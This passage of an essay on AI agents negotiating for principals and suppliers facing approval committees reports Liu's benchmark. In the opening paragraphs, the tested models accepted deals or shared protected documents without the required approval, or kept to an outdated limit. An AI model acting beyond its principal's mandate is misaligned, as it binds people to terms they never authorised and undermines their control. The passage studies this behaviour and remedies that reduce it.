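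Liu tested 17 models, which agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. After a principal tightened the limit, 13 percent of the agreements satisfied only the old limit. A supplier could therefore have an accurate copy of an agent's mandate and still receive an acceptance that the agent had no authority to give. Checking the deal against the mandate would be safer than relying on the agent's acceptance.

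Software can do some of this checking. With Qwen3.5-9B, a program that blocked unauthorized steps reduced these breaches from 12 percent of negotiations to 2 percent, while a written checklist of the agent's duties reduced them only to 8 percent. Liu tried these remedies on only that model, and none of the 17 models was among the strongest available in 2026.

The benchmark also shows why a representative may not want to declare everything. Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the principal's limit once it learned that limit. A simple rule-based agent captured 70 percent of the available gain, but it captured none after adding one sentence that revealed its limit. Most counterparties would probably exploit the information less thoroughly, and Liu notes that current AI negotiators often fail to use it at all. But even a statement about approval can affect the price. If a supplier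 learns that the purchasing manager can sign for up to $50,000, it has a reason to quote $49,900, because that price avoids the committee and the manager has shown that she can spend that much.

Declared mandates can also be false or vague, and the benchmark includes two kinds of false claim about authority. In some scenarios, an institution's representative says its offer is final and falsely claims that there is nobody above it to ask. The agents asked for a supervisor or another form of escalation in only 56 percent of these negotiations. In other scenarios, the counterparty invents a legal or policy limit on what it can offer. These invented limits made no clear difference to how often the agents did their job faithfully. But an agent that believed the limit and settled for a worse price within its mandate would still have counted as faithful, so the result doesn't show that the agents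 recognized the claim as false.

Every principal in the benchmark is an individual who replies at once and approves any offer within the current limit, whereas a committee may take a month to reply and then refuse. Liu measures duties that an agent owes its own principal and has not yet reported results from a check for false claims to the other side, so the benchmark gives no evidence about whether agents would treat a counterpart's factions honestly.

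### Using both approaches

An agent can use the representative's answers to simplify its forecast. If the purchasing manager can sign alone and the firm confirms this, the agent doesn't need to model the committee. If she needs the committee's approval, she can list the approvers and explain the voting rule, so the agent only has to estimate the votes. Nobody appears to have tested this combination of questions and forecasting with AI agents and a divided committee.

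A conditional offer reduces the harm from mistakes in the estimates. The supplier can state that the contract takes effect only after the committee approves it, and start no work until then. Suppose that, with this condition, a failed vote in the earlier example loses the supplier 1 instead of 6. Under majority rule, the standard offer is then worth 7.25 on average and the improved offer 6.9, so the supplier no longer needs to add the extra liability cover. The condition should have a deadline, because otherwise the buyer can keep the offer in reserve while it looks for a better one.

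Conditions on an offer can also expose some false claims about needing approval. If the offer depends on a recorded board decision by a set date, a manager who invented the board's role has to arrange a real decision or admit that she can sign without one. If she says only that she needs to "run it past some people", the agent can ask who they are, what they have to approve and when they will decide.

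An early check with the people who will vote can be worth more than a better forecast. Suppose again that the committee requires unanimity, a failed vote costs 6, and the votes are independent. Without more information, the supplier's best choice is the improved offer, which barely breaks even. Suppose the agent can find out whether legal would accept the standard offer. If legal would, that offer has a 54 percent chance of passing and is worth 2.6 on average. If not, the improved offer's extra liability cover would win legal over only 60 percent of the time, so even that offer would lose money on average and the supplier should stop. The two answers are equally likely, so the check raises the supplier's expected profit from almost nothing to about 1.3.

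This assumes that legal will answer honestly, but legal may exaggerate its objections to win a concession. The agent can reduce that incentive by asking about a specific clause before offering to change anything. It should also ask through the purchasing manager, or at least with her agreement, because she may know that legal's real concern is a clause the supplier could easily drop, and she will have to defend the contract to her colleagues when they vote.
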